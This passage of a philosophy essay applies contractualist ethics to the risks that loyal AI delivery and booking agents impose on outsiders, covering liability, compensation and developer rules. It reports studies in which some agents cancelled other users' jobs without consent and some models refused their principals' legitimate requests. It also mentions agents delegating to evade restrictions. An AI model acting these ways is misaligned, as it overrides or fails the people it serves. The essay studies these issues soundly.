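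This approach can leave a principal with the benefits of a risky agent and none of the liability, whereas Cai would have everyone who benefits contribute. The difference matters less if developers pass the cost on to principals through higher prices. The most important thing for the victim is that somebody pays. A California statute, AB 316, helps by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just because the system acted autonomously. But, as Yao notes, it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

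Courts have begun to hold companies liable for harms involving AI. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, reports that in August 2025 an American jury for the first time found a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers. That defence would be even weaker against a pedestrian hit by a van, who would have had no answer to check.

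### When nobody was careless

To get compensation, an injured person often has to show that somebody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether carelessness is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger agents pose to third parties. The fast policy shows why it may not be. Under a common formula for negligence, a company doesn't have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The safety check costs 5,000 times as much as the harm it would be expected to prevent, so a court using this formula would find it reasonable to skip the check. The ten people injured each year would then get nothing, and without compensation the ex post view forbids the policy.

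In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that people who never chose to interact with an agent, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, should have a claim against both the agent's developer and its deployer. Leaving the loss with the cyclist would not make anyone safer, since he could hardly have avoided the car. Herbosch would generally make developers strictly liable. But existing American product law treats most AI errors as design defects, and a victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. If the design was reasonable, the victim may bear the whole loss.

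Herbosch makes an exception for agents that bring large benefits to society. A developer receives only part of those benefits, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage it from building useful systems. He suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies should then cover some of the cost. A contractualist could accept this, because the victim's complaint depends on whether she is compensated, not on who pays.

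### Tracing an injury to an agent

A victim with a good claim in principle still has to show what caused her injury. Herbosch notes that well-designed agents sometimes make harmful mistakes too, so it can be hard to prove that a better agent would have avoided the accident. American courts usually ask whether the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the harm. In a more realistic version of the original example, checked vans would injure 12 people a year and unchecked vans 22. Skipping the check then accounts for ten of the 22 injuries, or about 45%. If nothing distinguishes one accident from another, no victim can meet the standard, even though the check would have prevented ten of the injuries.

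Some courts deal with a similar problem in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. If courts extended this to the vans, each of the 22 victims would get about 45% of her loss. The company would pay the right total, but every victim would bear more than half of her loss herself. On the ex post view, the victims whom the check would have protected would still have a strong complaint.

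Better records would help in some cases. Yao wants courts to reconstruct what happened from an agent's log of instructions, actions and approvals, and to hold missing records against whoever controlled them. Herbosch notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires some logging, and that the EU had proposed shifting the burden of proof in AI cases. Such a shift matters particularly to outsiders, who have no access to the logs.

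A victim may also be unable to tell which company's agent injured her. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* cites two American cases about this problem. In *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction, and the injured man couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could show that he wasn't responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, the plaintiff couldn't identify which manufacturer had made the drug that harmed her, so the court allowed her to recover from several of them in proportion to their market shares.

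Dividing liability by market share would work well for the 2,500 companies that each supply agents to 4,000 principals. A $500,000 injury would cost each company $200. Ten injuries a year would cost it $2,000, or 50 cents per principal. But the defendants in both cases were allegedly at fault, and companies that reasonably skip the check are not at fault. A compensation fund avoids this difficulty because nobody has to prove fault or identify the agent. *Regarding a Risk‐Pooling System of compensation* (Song 2019) defends compensation based on pooling risks.

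### How reliable the payment must be

Haykel compares three policies for harms caused by AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information, and no-fault compensation. An ex post contractualist should be wary of immunity unless a fund pays the victims instead. Audits may reduce injuries, but anyone still injured would lose the compensation that made the risk justifiable to her.

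Ordinary liability may not be reliable enough either. Suppose injured residents recover their full losses in 99% of cases, which is more than any system of lawsuits could be expected to achieve. With ten injuries a year, the chance that at least one victim goes unpaid is still nearly 10%. If we weight her complaint of 995 units by that chance, as Otsuka and Horton do, it comes to about 95 units, far more than the 5 each resident gains from skipping the check. The fast policy becomes permissible only if no more than about one victim in 2,000 goes unpaid. So on the ex post view, the agents may skip the check only if a fund or insurer is almost certain to pay everyone they injure. On the ex ante view, the policy would remain permissible even if every claim failed, because a resident's expected loss from those failures would be only about a thousandth of a unit.

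A fund could not cover a fault that every agent shares. If the fault injured all ten million residents at once, compensation at $500,000 each would cost $5 trillion, and every contributor to the fund would also be a victim. But because such a disaster has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, probability-weighted ex post views would permit the policy without any compensation for the disaster. The same views would require a nearly perfect guarantee of compensation for ten scattered injuries a year, which the region could easily afford.

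## 2025 and 2026: who gains and who loses from loyal AI agents

The ex ante case for the fast policy has mostly assumed that every resident has a delivery agent. Suppose instead that two million of the ten million residents have none. They face the same one-in-a-million annual risk as everyone else but gain nothing from faster deliveries. Compared with the checked policy, each of the eight million users still expects to gain 4.999 units, while each non-user expects to lose 0.001. About two of the ten people injured each year will be non-users.

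### Two ex ante tests

Frick's justification for the risky vaccine doesn't extend to non-users, so the ex ante Pareto principle no longer recommends the fast policy. The principle doesn't forbid the policy either, because it doesn't apply when some people would lose.

As Rüger defines their view, ex ante contractualists then have to compare complaints. A user's complaint against the checked policy is about 5,000 times as strong as a non-user's complaint against the fast policy, so they permit the fast policy, as they permit air travel in James's case of the farmer under the flight path.

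Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues for a stricter test, that regulators should permit a risky activity only if its expected value isn't negative for anyone. One of his examples is drilling for shale gas where he lives. He wouldn't sell any drilling rights and would face some risk to his health, so he would probably lose even if the drilling did more good than harm overall. He concludes that he could reasonably reject it.

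This doesn't follow from Scanlon's test alone, because someone else may have a stronger objection to a ban. Morgan-Knapp says that contractualists object to cost-benefit analysis because it lets benefits to some people make up for harms to others. But the strongest-complaint rule also allows this if any beneficiary would gain more than the person harmed would lose. Morgan-Knapp's test is closer to a right not to be made worse off for other people's benefit. James moved towards it in his 2017 article on systemic risk, where he wanted everyone who bears a risk to expect to gain.

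If every expected loser had a veto, the stricter test would forbid far too much, including the flights over Fried's Amish farmers. Morgan-Knapp accepts that this would be absurd. His solution is to make the people who gain from an activity share enough of the benefit that nobody expects to lose. For example, taxes on air travel could pay for medical care or schools for the Amish.

In the delivery example, this would cost very little. If $500,000 makes up for a 1,000-unit injury, as before, a non-user's risk is worth 50 cents a year. Paying that to two million people would cost $1 million, or 12.5 cents for each user. (A fund for injured non-users would have the same expected value and avoid Endörfer's callousness objection.)

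Once the payment is available, the strongest-complaint rule requires it too. Withholding it would leave each non-user 0.001 units worse off, while making it would leave each user only 0.00025 units worse off, assuming that money is worth the same to everyone. Both tests then support skipping the check and paying the non-users.

The strongest-complaint rule and Morgan-Knapp's test again give different results if most people are non-users. Suppose that eight million people have no agent and two million do. Each user would have to give up 0.004 units to spare each non-user a loss of 0.001, so the strongest-complaint rule no longer requires the payment. Morgan-Knapp's test still requires it, and each user would keep 4.995 units after paying. It seems wrong for people to lose their claim to payment because too many others bear the same risk for nothing. A defender of the rule could say that non-users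 also object to others profiting from a danger without sharing the profit, but that complaint doesn't depend on anyone's expected loss.

The difference is starker when very few people benefit. If only 1,000 residents have agents, but these are so dangerous that everybody's risk is still one in a million, the total gain is 5,000 units a year and the expected loss is 10,000. The strongest-complaint rule permits this, because no non-user loses more than 0.001 units and each user gains almost 5. Under Morgan-Knapp's test, each user would owe about 10 units to the people she endangers, which is more than she gains, so the agents would have to run the check.

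Morgan-Knapp presents his test as more cautious than cost-benefit analysis, and it is when regulators satisfy it by setting safety rules. In his example, a cheaper casing for a gas well is more likely to leak. The savings go to companies, investors and customers, so they can't offset the risk to a neighbour who gets none of them. His test therefore requires a stronger casing than cost-benefit analysis would.

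If payments are allowed, much of this extra caution disappears. Without payments, the strongest-complaint rule limits the annual risk to 0.25%, because above that a non-user's expected loss is greater than a user's net gain. With payments, the limit rises to 0.4%, the same as under cost-benefit analysis, because up to that point the gains to eight million users are large enough to cover the expected losses of two million non-users. A regulator who relied on payments could therefore satisfy Morgan-Knapp while allowing 40,000 injuries a year.

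Morgan-Knapp also recognises that payments could attract more risks to poor areas. A dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so it takes less money to make up for a poor person's risk. He replies that the people in these areas would at least not expect to be worse off, and that the government as a whole should deal with past injustice by whatever means are most suitable. This is only a partial answer, since residents could still object that a company chose their district because compensating them costs less.

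### What to compare the policy with

Whether anyone loses from loyal agents depends on what would happen without them. Suppose human couriers used to deliver everything, their service was no better than that of the checked vans, and they exposed each resident to a three-in-a-million annual risk of the same injury. Then even a non-user is safer with unchecked agents than she was with human couriers.

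Loyal agents can also be compared with impartial agents, which give a stranger's safety the same weight as their principal's convenience. Impartial agents wouldn't run the full safety check, because it would burden users by a total of 40 million units a year to prevent an expected loss of 10,000. But they would use the sensor from the earlier example, which halves the number of injuries. It burdens each user by 0.0002 units, or 1,600 in total, and prevents an expected loss of 5,000. A loyal agent has almost no reason to use the sensor, since its principal bears the burden and nearly all the extra safety goes to other people.

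The table shows how much each person's prospects improve or worsen under the fast policy, without the sensor or any payments, in each comparison:

| Compared with | Each user | Each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Human couriers | +5.002 | +0.002 |
| Agents that run the check | +4.999 | −0.001 |
| Impartial agents that use the sensor | −0.0003 | −0.0005 |

The fast policy makes everyone better off than they were with human couriers, but worse off than they would be if the agents had the sensor. Contractualists have no reason to give special weight to how things used to be. They ask whether someone could reasonably reject a principle given the alternatives, and everybody would prefer the alternative with the sensor. The improvement over human couriers is a good reason to adopt agents, but it doesn't excuse the developers for leaving out the sensor.

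Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal for choosing among alternatives in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that all relevant stakeholders should agree on these standards. Many systems could then serve different people's ends in ways that benefit everyone and limit harm. A non-user whom a van might hit is a stakeholder, and she would have no reason to agree to a standard for delivery agents that left out a sensor whose benefit to her exceeded the burden it placed on any other person.

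A regulator also has to decide how many risks to consider together. A non-user might lose 0.001 units from delivery agents and gain much more from other risks that society permits, such as buses and ambulances. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Morgan-Knapp discusses, thinks exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that benefits her and whose benefits she uses. He rejects assessing each risk separately, because almost every industrial chemical endangers somebody who doesn't want the product. No regulator could assess all of society's risks at once, so he settles on whole sectors, such as transport or healthcare.

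Morgan-Knapp objects that sectors don't solve the problem, because the Amish are likely to lose from modern transport as a whole. Another problem is that the non-user would have her buses and ambulances even if the delivery agents ran the check. If these services are worth 2 units a year to her, she has 1.999 units with the fast policy and 2 with the checked one, so her gain from the buses gives her no reason to accept the unchecked vans.

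Offsetting makes more sense when the gain and the loss come from the same principle. A non-user who drives to work puts agent users at a small risk for her own convenience. If she wants a principle that permits this, she can hardly reject it for also permitting agent users to put her at a similar risk with their deliveries. This argument doesn't work for people who neither drive nor use agents. The case for paying them is strongest, because they bear other people's risks and impose hardly any of their own.

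### Who has an agent

Surveys suggest that two million non-users in ten million is optimistic. In June 2026, Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reported that 49% of American adults had used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes the survey, which covered 5,119 adults in February. About a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, and 38% of employed adults used them for work.

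These figures are about chatbots, and many chatbot users have never let an AI system book, buy or send anything for them. The share of adults with their own agent was therefore probably well below 49%. If 49% of the city region's residents had agents, non-users would slightly outnumber users. Each user would then have to give up a little more than each non-user received, so the strongest-complaint rule would no longer require the payment. It is hard to believe that what users owe to non-users changes when the share of users falls from 51% to 49%.

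The survey also found that only 23% of people expected AI to have a positive impact on their own lives, while 31% expected a negative one. They might be wrong, and they were judging AI in general, most of which has nothing to do with loyal agents. Still, someone who wants to justify a policy to each person by saying that she can expect to gain from it should know that many people don't expect AI to benefit them.

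Having an agent is also a matter of degree. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes whether people have agents, how good the agents are and how many each person has. It points out that a working agent requires access to an AI model and also to software and infrastructure that only a few companies provided at the time. A resident with a slow, unreliable delivery agent might gain 1 unit a year while her neighbour gains 5. She still gains far more than the 0.001 units she expects to lose, so differences in quality hardly matter when the only danger is a rare injury.

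The reason a person has no agent matters somewhat. Someone who could easily get one but doesn't want it has chosen to forgo the 5 units. Her complaint of 0.001 units remains, because she didn't choose the risk from the vans, which pass her house either way. Someone who can't afford an agent, or whose area has no service, can also object to being left out. Giving her an agent would answer both complaints and would be worth thousands of times more to her than the 50 cents.

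### When one person's gain is another's loss

The delivery example understates what non-users can lose, because one resident's parcel doesn't prevent another from getting hers. But many agents will compete for things in short supply. Suppose 200 people want one of 100 medical appointments this week, each worth 8 units to the person who gets it. Without agents, everybody has a 50% chance. If 160 of the people have agents that book appointments as soon as they become available, these agents take all 100. A user's chance rises to 62.5%, a gain of 1 unit, and a non-user's falls to zero, a loss of 4.

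The strongest-complaint rule forbids agents from doing this, and so does Morgan-Knapp's test unless the users make up the loss, even though the agents haven't physically endangered anybody. If the other 40 people get agents too, everyone is back at 50%, and the only gain is that nobody has to do the booking herself. Once others have agents, a person may need one just to avoid falling behind.

The quality of agents matters much more here. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents of unequal ability negotiate, the weaker one predictably does worse. If this continues, people with more resources could use their agents to dominate people with fewer. The paper discusses proposed remedies, including a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. But it argues that agents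 could greatly reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users. Someone with a mediocre agent might therefore lose to people with better ones and still be better off than when she faced the platforms alone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about agents that share scarce resources. It tests up to five AI models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In one, researchers' agents share a limited budget for running jobs. In another, programmers' agents compete to get their code merged before a deadline. The other two involve urgent patients at a fully booked clinic and groups arranging a shared meal or trip.

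In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had her own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The table gives average results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents could communicate. For the research budget and the code deadline, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up an appointment got a new one.

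| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the meal and trip scenarios, one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The coordinator also did better in the nine of these scenarios that involved safety, including one where somebody had to eat early because of her medication.

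These results count against separate agents for users who are equally likely to be in any position. A researcher who didn't know how important her jobs would be could expect less than half as much from a team of Opus 5 agents as from a coordinator. But a researcher who knew her jobs were the least important might prefer her own agent, because the coordinator would probably put her last.

The experiments don't show that loyalty caused the gap. In the largest research teams, only 10% of the Sonnet 5 agents ever did anything. In the meal and trip scenarios, the agent that placed the order had nearly always received the person's request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran the episodes in which separate agents had failed, with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns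 succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule.

At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often failed their own principals, apparently because they were too considerate of other people. The scenarios required moving a routine patient to make room for an urgent one, but the agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. When they were instructed to insist on a same-day appointment, act on everything they heard and finish the booking before ending the call, their success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So separate agents can do better than a coordinator if they have suitable rules.

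In the research setting, agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 never did. The group usually achieved more in episodes with these overrides. To a utilitarian, that might justify the overrides, but a researcher whose job was cancelled can object on her own behalf, whatever the group gained. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against those of people.

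*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) points to another cause that has little to do with loyalty. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice and get in each other's way. In the experiments, groups of nine agents shared resources and had eight jobs to complete. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number didn't produce this gain, and different numbers made no difference with a third model.

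None of these experiments included people without agents, except perhaps the routine patients at the clinic. The experiments also didn't compare agents with people doing the tasks themselves, and a team that achieves 30% of the best result might still do better than tired researchers managing their own jobs at night. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios to make users' requests conflict, so the results don't show how often agents will conflict in ordinary use.

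### Cars that protect their passengers

In a 2017 article that Thoma discusses, Gogoll and Müller argued that owners who can choose their own car's settings face a similar problem. They considered an unavoidable crash in which the car can protect either its own passengers or other people.

In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their article, Pan (2022) considers three people travelling in two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either. If every car protects its own passengers, an average of 1.5 people die in a dilemma of this kind. A compulsory setting that minimises deaths reduces the average to one, so each person's chance of dying falls from one in two to one in three.

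Each owner still has a reason to choose the selfish setting, whatever the others do. If their cars minimise deaths, hers can protect her at their expense, and if their cars are selfish, she would be foolish to leave herself unprotected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone ends up worse off when each owner does what is best for herself. Making the death-minimising setting compulsory solves it, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours compulsion.

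But this relies on everyone being equally likely to be in each position. Suppose one of the cars carries two people and the other only one, and that with selfish settings each car is equally likely to be the one that loses. A man who always drives alone then has a 50% chance of dying, whereas under the compulsory setting he is always sacrificed. The compulsory setting is worse for him and better for people who travel in full cars, so it isn't in everybody's interest. His complaint is exactly as strong as that of each person in the other car, and a contractualist could choose the compulsory setting only by counting the people on each side to break the tie. A pedestrian who never rides in a car gains nothing from selfish settings and has every reason to want them banned.

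These calculations are about which people a car would sacrifice in a rare emergency, but how often the cars hit anybody matters more to most outsiders. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

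The reductions were just as large for people outside the cars. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 that human drivers would have had. Injury crashes involving cyclists fell by 86%. At these rates, the taxis would have to drive about 13 times as many miles as the human drivers they replaced before they injured more pedestrians in total. So even someone who never takes a Waymo can expect to gain compared with human driving.

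In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found similar results in its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, they had 4% more of these reportable crashes, but the sample there was small. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors, whose records may not be as good.

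The figures are weaker evidence about loyalty, because Waymo decides how its taxis drive. A passenger in a hurry can't tell her car to take more risks with pedestrians. In Thoma's terms, the car acts for a high-level agent. Its record shows that an AI system can serve a customer and make strangers safer, but not that strangers would still be safer if each customer chose the settings.

The human drivers Waymo compares itself with include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A pedestrian already has a good complaint against such drivers, so it may be reasonable for her to ask for more than a car that is safer than they are. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more relevant to her, but Waymo says this would be difficult because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Waymo also says its crash figures aren't meant to establish how safe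 is safe enough.

An average could also hide a group like the wheelchair users whom the delivery vans failed to recognise. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand belongs to such a group, and a driverless car is ten times as likely to hit her as a human driver is. If everyone else's risk fell by 93%, the average would still fall by 92%. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether such a group exists.

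## 2025 and 2026: rules limiting what loyal agents may do to outsiders

A developer that suspects its agents endanger some hidden group can look for the group, add a precaution for everyone or do nothing. Its duties to outsiders depend partly on how burdensome each option is. Ex ante and ex post contractualists both require precautions that impose only a small burden, but they disagree greatly about which burdens count as small.

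Suppose a precaution would eliminate the one-in-a-million annual risk and impose a burden of *b* units a year on each user. As before, if everyone has an agent, the ex ante view requires the precaution when *b* is below 0.001, and the ex post view requires it when *b* is 500 or less.

Both limits double if some residents have no agent. Ex ante, a non-user's complaint about the missing precaution is 0.001, and a user's complaint about having to take it is *b* − 0.001. These complaints are equal when *b* is 0.002. On the ex post view, an injured non-user has gained nothing from the faster deliveries, so her complaint is the full 1,000. Only a burden as bad as the injury could outweigh it.

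| Highest burden per user at which the view still requires the precaution | Everyone has an agent | Some people have none |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Ex post, without compensation | 500 | 1,000 |

The safety check, at 5 units, falls between the limits, as would most precautions that people are likely to dispute. The gap narrows as the harm becomes more likely, because only the ex ante limit rises with the risk. If everyone had an agent and a 10% annual chance of injury, the limits would be 100 and 500. The two views therefore differ most on rare harms, the kind that well-tested software mostly causes.

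The ex ante limit is low, but it can still require a lot of software. At the earlier rate, 0.001 units is worth 50 cents a year, or half a cent for each of an agent's hundred dispatches. Suppose a second AI model could review every dispatch for a tenth of a cent, or ten cents a year per user. The ex ante view would require the review if it prevented more than a fifth of the injuries. If the price halved, the threshold would fall to a tenth. So the ex ante view requires more care from AI agents as computing gets cheaper.

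Precautions are also a burden when they stop agents from doing harmless work. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 AI models as agents that dealt with other people on a principal's behalf, for example to sell a used car. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of trials. Three others failed in more than half, mostly because they refused legitimate requests from their own principals. Skipping the safety check is worth 0.05 units per dispatch, and losing a delivery is presumably worse than waiting for it. A precaution that removed all the danger but made agents wrongly refuse more than one delivery in 5,000 would therefore exceed the ex ante limit.

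### What an agent can cheaply find out

Frick permits us to endanger people we can't identify only when finding out who they are would be too burdensome. He doesn't discuss AI, but his reasoning suggests that an agent loses this permission if it can easily find out. A developer can hardly tell someone on the depot road that the fast policy was her best option given what it could learn with reasonable effort, if a quick search of its records would have revealed the danger.

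Suppose again that all ten expected injuries fall on the 500 people who live there, and that one dispatch in 10,000 uses the road. Checking only those dispatches would impose a total burden of 5,000 units a year on the region and prevent an expected loss of 10,000 units. If the developer knew that such a road existed but not which one it was, spending up to 5,000 units, or $2.5 million, to identify it would improve everyone's prospects. If the developer thought there was only a 1% chance that such a road existed, the limit would be about $25,000, which would still pay for a thorough search of existing records.

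On the ex post view, knowing who is in danger doesn't make their complaint any stronger, but it greatly reduces the burden of protecting them. The burden on each resident falls from 5 units to 0.0005, and both views then require the check on the depot road. Easily obtained information can therefore lead the two views to agree on what to do, even though they still disagree in theory.

An agent may also learn of a danger in the middle of a task. Frick's decomposition test requires each step to be justifiable when the agent takes it, so an agent allowed to start a delivery may not always be allowed to finish it. Since skipping the check gains the principal 0.05 units per dispatch, a particular person's complaint becomes stronger than the principal's once that person's chance of injury exceeds 1 in 20,000. If the agent learns that a child on the route now has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being hit,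 the child's complaint is 1 unit, and the agent must slow down or go another way. It can ignore small changes in risk, because an ordinary unchecked dispatch has only a one-in-100-million chance of injuring anyone.

A human dispatcher might reasonably give the excuse that the van had already left, but it is a much weaker excuse for an agent that is still in contact with the van and can plan a new route in seconds.

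One of two difficulties with this argument comes from Rüger's opaque boxes, where every hostage had reason to want you not to look. Suppose a search would identify one resident who is certain to be hit unless all ten million agents run the safety check. The agents would then have to run it, and everyone else would lose 5 units. Before the search, therefore, every resident has better prospects if nobody looks. An ex ante contractualist who still insists on the search has to appeal to something besides people's prospects, such as James's view that complaints depend on what others could reasonably have found out. I doubt this fully resolves the hostage case, but the problem should seldom arise with delivery agents, because they can usually protect a known person by changing a route.

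The other difficulty is privacy. To find out who is likely to be on a street, the agents might have to track ten million people's phones. If being tracked burdened each resident by 0.01 units a year, the tracking would be ten times as bad as the risk it was meant to remove. Information counts as easy to obtain only if gathering it also places little burden on the people it is about. This favours searching records that the agents already hold for good reasons over collecting new ones.

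### Loyalty within the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. For high-stakes settings such as government, they want developers to design agents that rigorously comply with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and worry that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

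O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, whereas the law today regulates software only through the people responsible for it. Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works badly for vague standards. Current AI models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so a future agent could find the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues see these duties as a complement to holding principals liable for what their agents do. The duties matter most in settings such as government, where lawsuits are a weak safeguard because officials and the state often have immunity.

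Both ex ante and ex post contractualists have reason to support the proposal. An outsider can't know what all principals have told their agents, but she can have some idea of what the law forbids, and this gives her the assurance that Scanlon thinks people want from principles. Ex post contractualists have a further reason, because an agent's refusal can prevent a death, which no payment makes up for.

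The effect on delivery agents depends on which laws they have to follow. If these include the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, the agents must use the cheap sensor that merely loyal agents would leave out, since it prevents more harm than it costs. But reasonable care, as courts usually understand it, wouldn't require the full safety check. So following the law gives outsiders about as much protection as the ex ante view does when everyone has similar prospects. To get these agents to run the full check, an ex post contractualist would have to persuade legislators to require it.

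Some legal conduct is also hard to justify on either view. For example, agents might not break any law by booking every medical appointment before people without agents can try.

### Developers' rules for their own models

Developers already write rules for their models without waiting for legislation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the businesses building on OpenAI's models can override the root-level rules at the top. These rules are mostly prohibitions, and they bar models from contributing to catastrophic risks, causing people direct physical harm or breaking the law. Below that level, models should generally follow instructions.

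OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

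These rules clearly cover outsiders, but they don't settle how to count small risks. Injuries are foreseeable only if the model considers the dispatches of all its copies instead of a single dispatch. Even then, it needs a way to weigh the injuries against the faster deliveries.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a change that directly concerns outsiders. Controlling and communicating side effects used to be a root-level principle but is now a user-level one, so users can explicitly override it. He reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that this made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but he still regrets the change.

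On either contractualist view, a complaint belongs to the person who bears the burden, so only she can waive it. A user can accept the risk that an agent will delete some of her old files while tidying her computer, but she can't accept that risk on a stranger's behalf. A contractualist would therefore let users override the rule for effects on themselves, but not for effects on outsiders. The remaining root-level rules limit the damage, since a user still can't authorise something illegal. They don't cover acts that are legal but burdensome, such as flooding a small charity with automated enquiries.

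Mowshowitz also finds that, in explaining the purpose of root-level rules, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on violations of law and the exposure of private information, though most of the key elements remain. A new provision bars models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Without it, a loyal agent could have another agent do what it may not do itself.

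Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, and is the final authority on both. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Rules make an agent's behaviour easier for outsiders to predict, but good judgement may protect them better when the agent discovers a danger that no rule covers, such as the one on the depot road.

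Neither company promises that its models will always behave as it intends. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect its rules.

These failures must count as part of the risk. Suppose a developer adopts a rule that would prevent all ten delivery injuries, but its agents follow the rule in only 90% of the cases where it matters. One expected injury a year remains, with about a 63% chance that somebody is hurt. On the ex post views that weight a complaint by this chance, the victim's complaint is still more than 600 units, so the developer must keep looking for ways to make its agents more reliable. On the ex ante view, the remaining risk gives each resident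 a complaint of only 0.0001 units, and the developer can stop once further improvements would burden each resident by more than that.

Tests of loyalty can also penalise agents for protecting outsiders. Li and Shi fail an agent for revealing something its principal wanted to withhold, such as the lowest price she would accept for her car. That is reasonable, because buyers and sellers can both keep such limits to themselves. But suppose the seller also wants to hide faulty brakes. Under the same scoring, an agent that warned the buyer would fail. If the brakes give the buyer a 1% chance of a 1,000-unit injury, his complaint is 10 units, while a seller who loses $2,000 by being honest loses about 4 units. The agent is also already talking to the buyer, so the difficulty of identifying him is no excuse. Li and Shi do include one category that protects third parties, in which an agent fails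 if it names other witnesses to an incident. A fuller test would also penalise agents for hiding dangers from the people they deal with.

### Letting agents work out what people would agree to

Developers could have agents reason about what the people affected would accept, instead of writing a rule for every situation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement those people would reach under ideal conditions. Working this out in full usually takes too many resources, so the system chooses a method to suit the case. It might bring in real people or simulate a negotiation between them when the stakes are high, and apply an existing rule when the stakes are low. It could also ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which suits a delivery agent whose own contribution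 to the danger is tiny.

Unlike Scanlon, they define a contract as something self-interested people would join because each expects to do better than she would with her best outside option. This standard is ex ante, and it is stricter than the strongest-complaint rule because a single person who expects to lose would refuse to join. In a footnote, they mention another possible goal, finding principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and think much of their account would still work.

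To make the standard precise, they use a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed. For each possible arrangement *x*, take each person's gain compared with what happens if they don't cooperate, Δ*u*, and multiply the gains together:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

The best arrangement is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains, so an arrangement that leaves somebody with almost nothing scores badly even if others gain a lot.

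In the delivery example, the result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose that eight million residents have agents, two million don't, and the agents must run the safety check unless everybody agrees otherwise. The fast policy produces a net gain of 39.99 million units. If people can pay each other, the product of their gains is largest when they split the total equally, so everyone gains 3.999 units. Each user then pays about 1 unit and each non-user receives about 4, or $2,000 a year at the earlier rate. A non-user's expected loss is only 50 cents, but she receives far more than that because the users need her consent.

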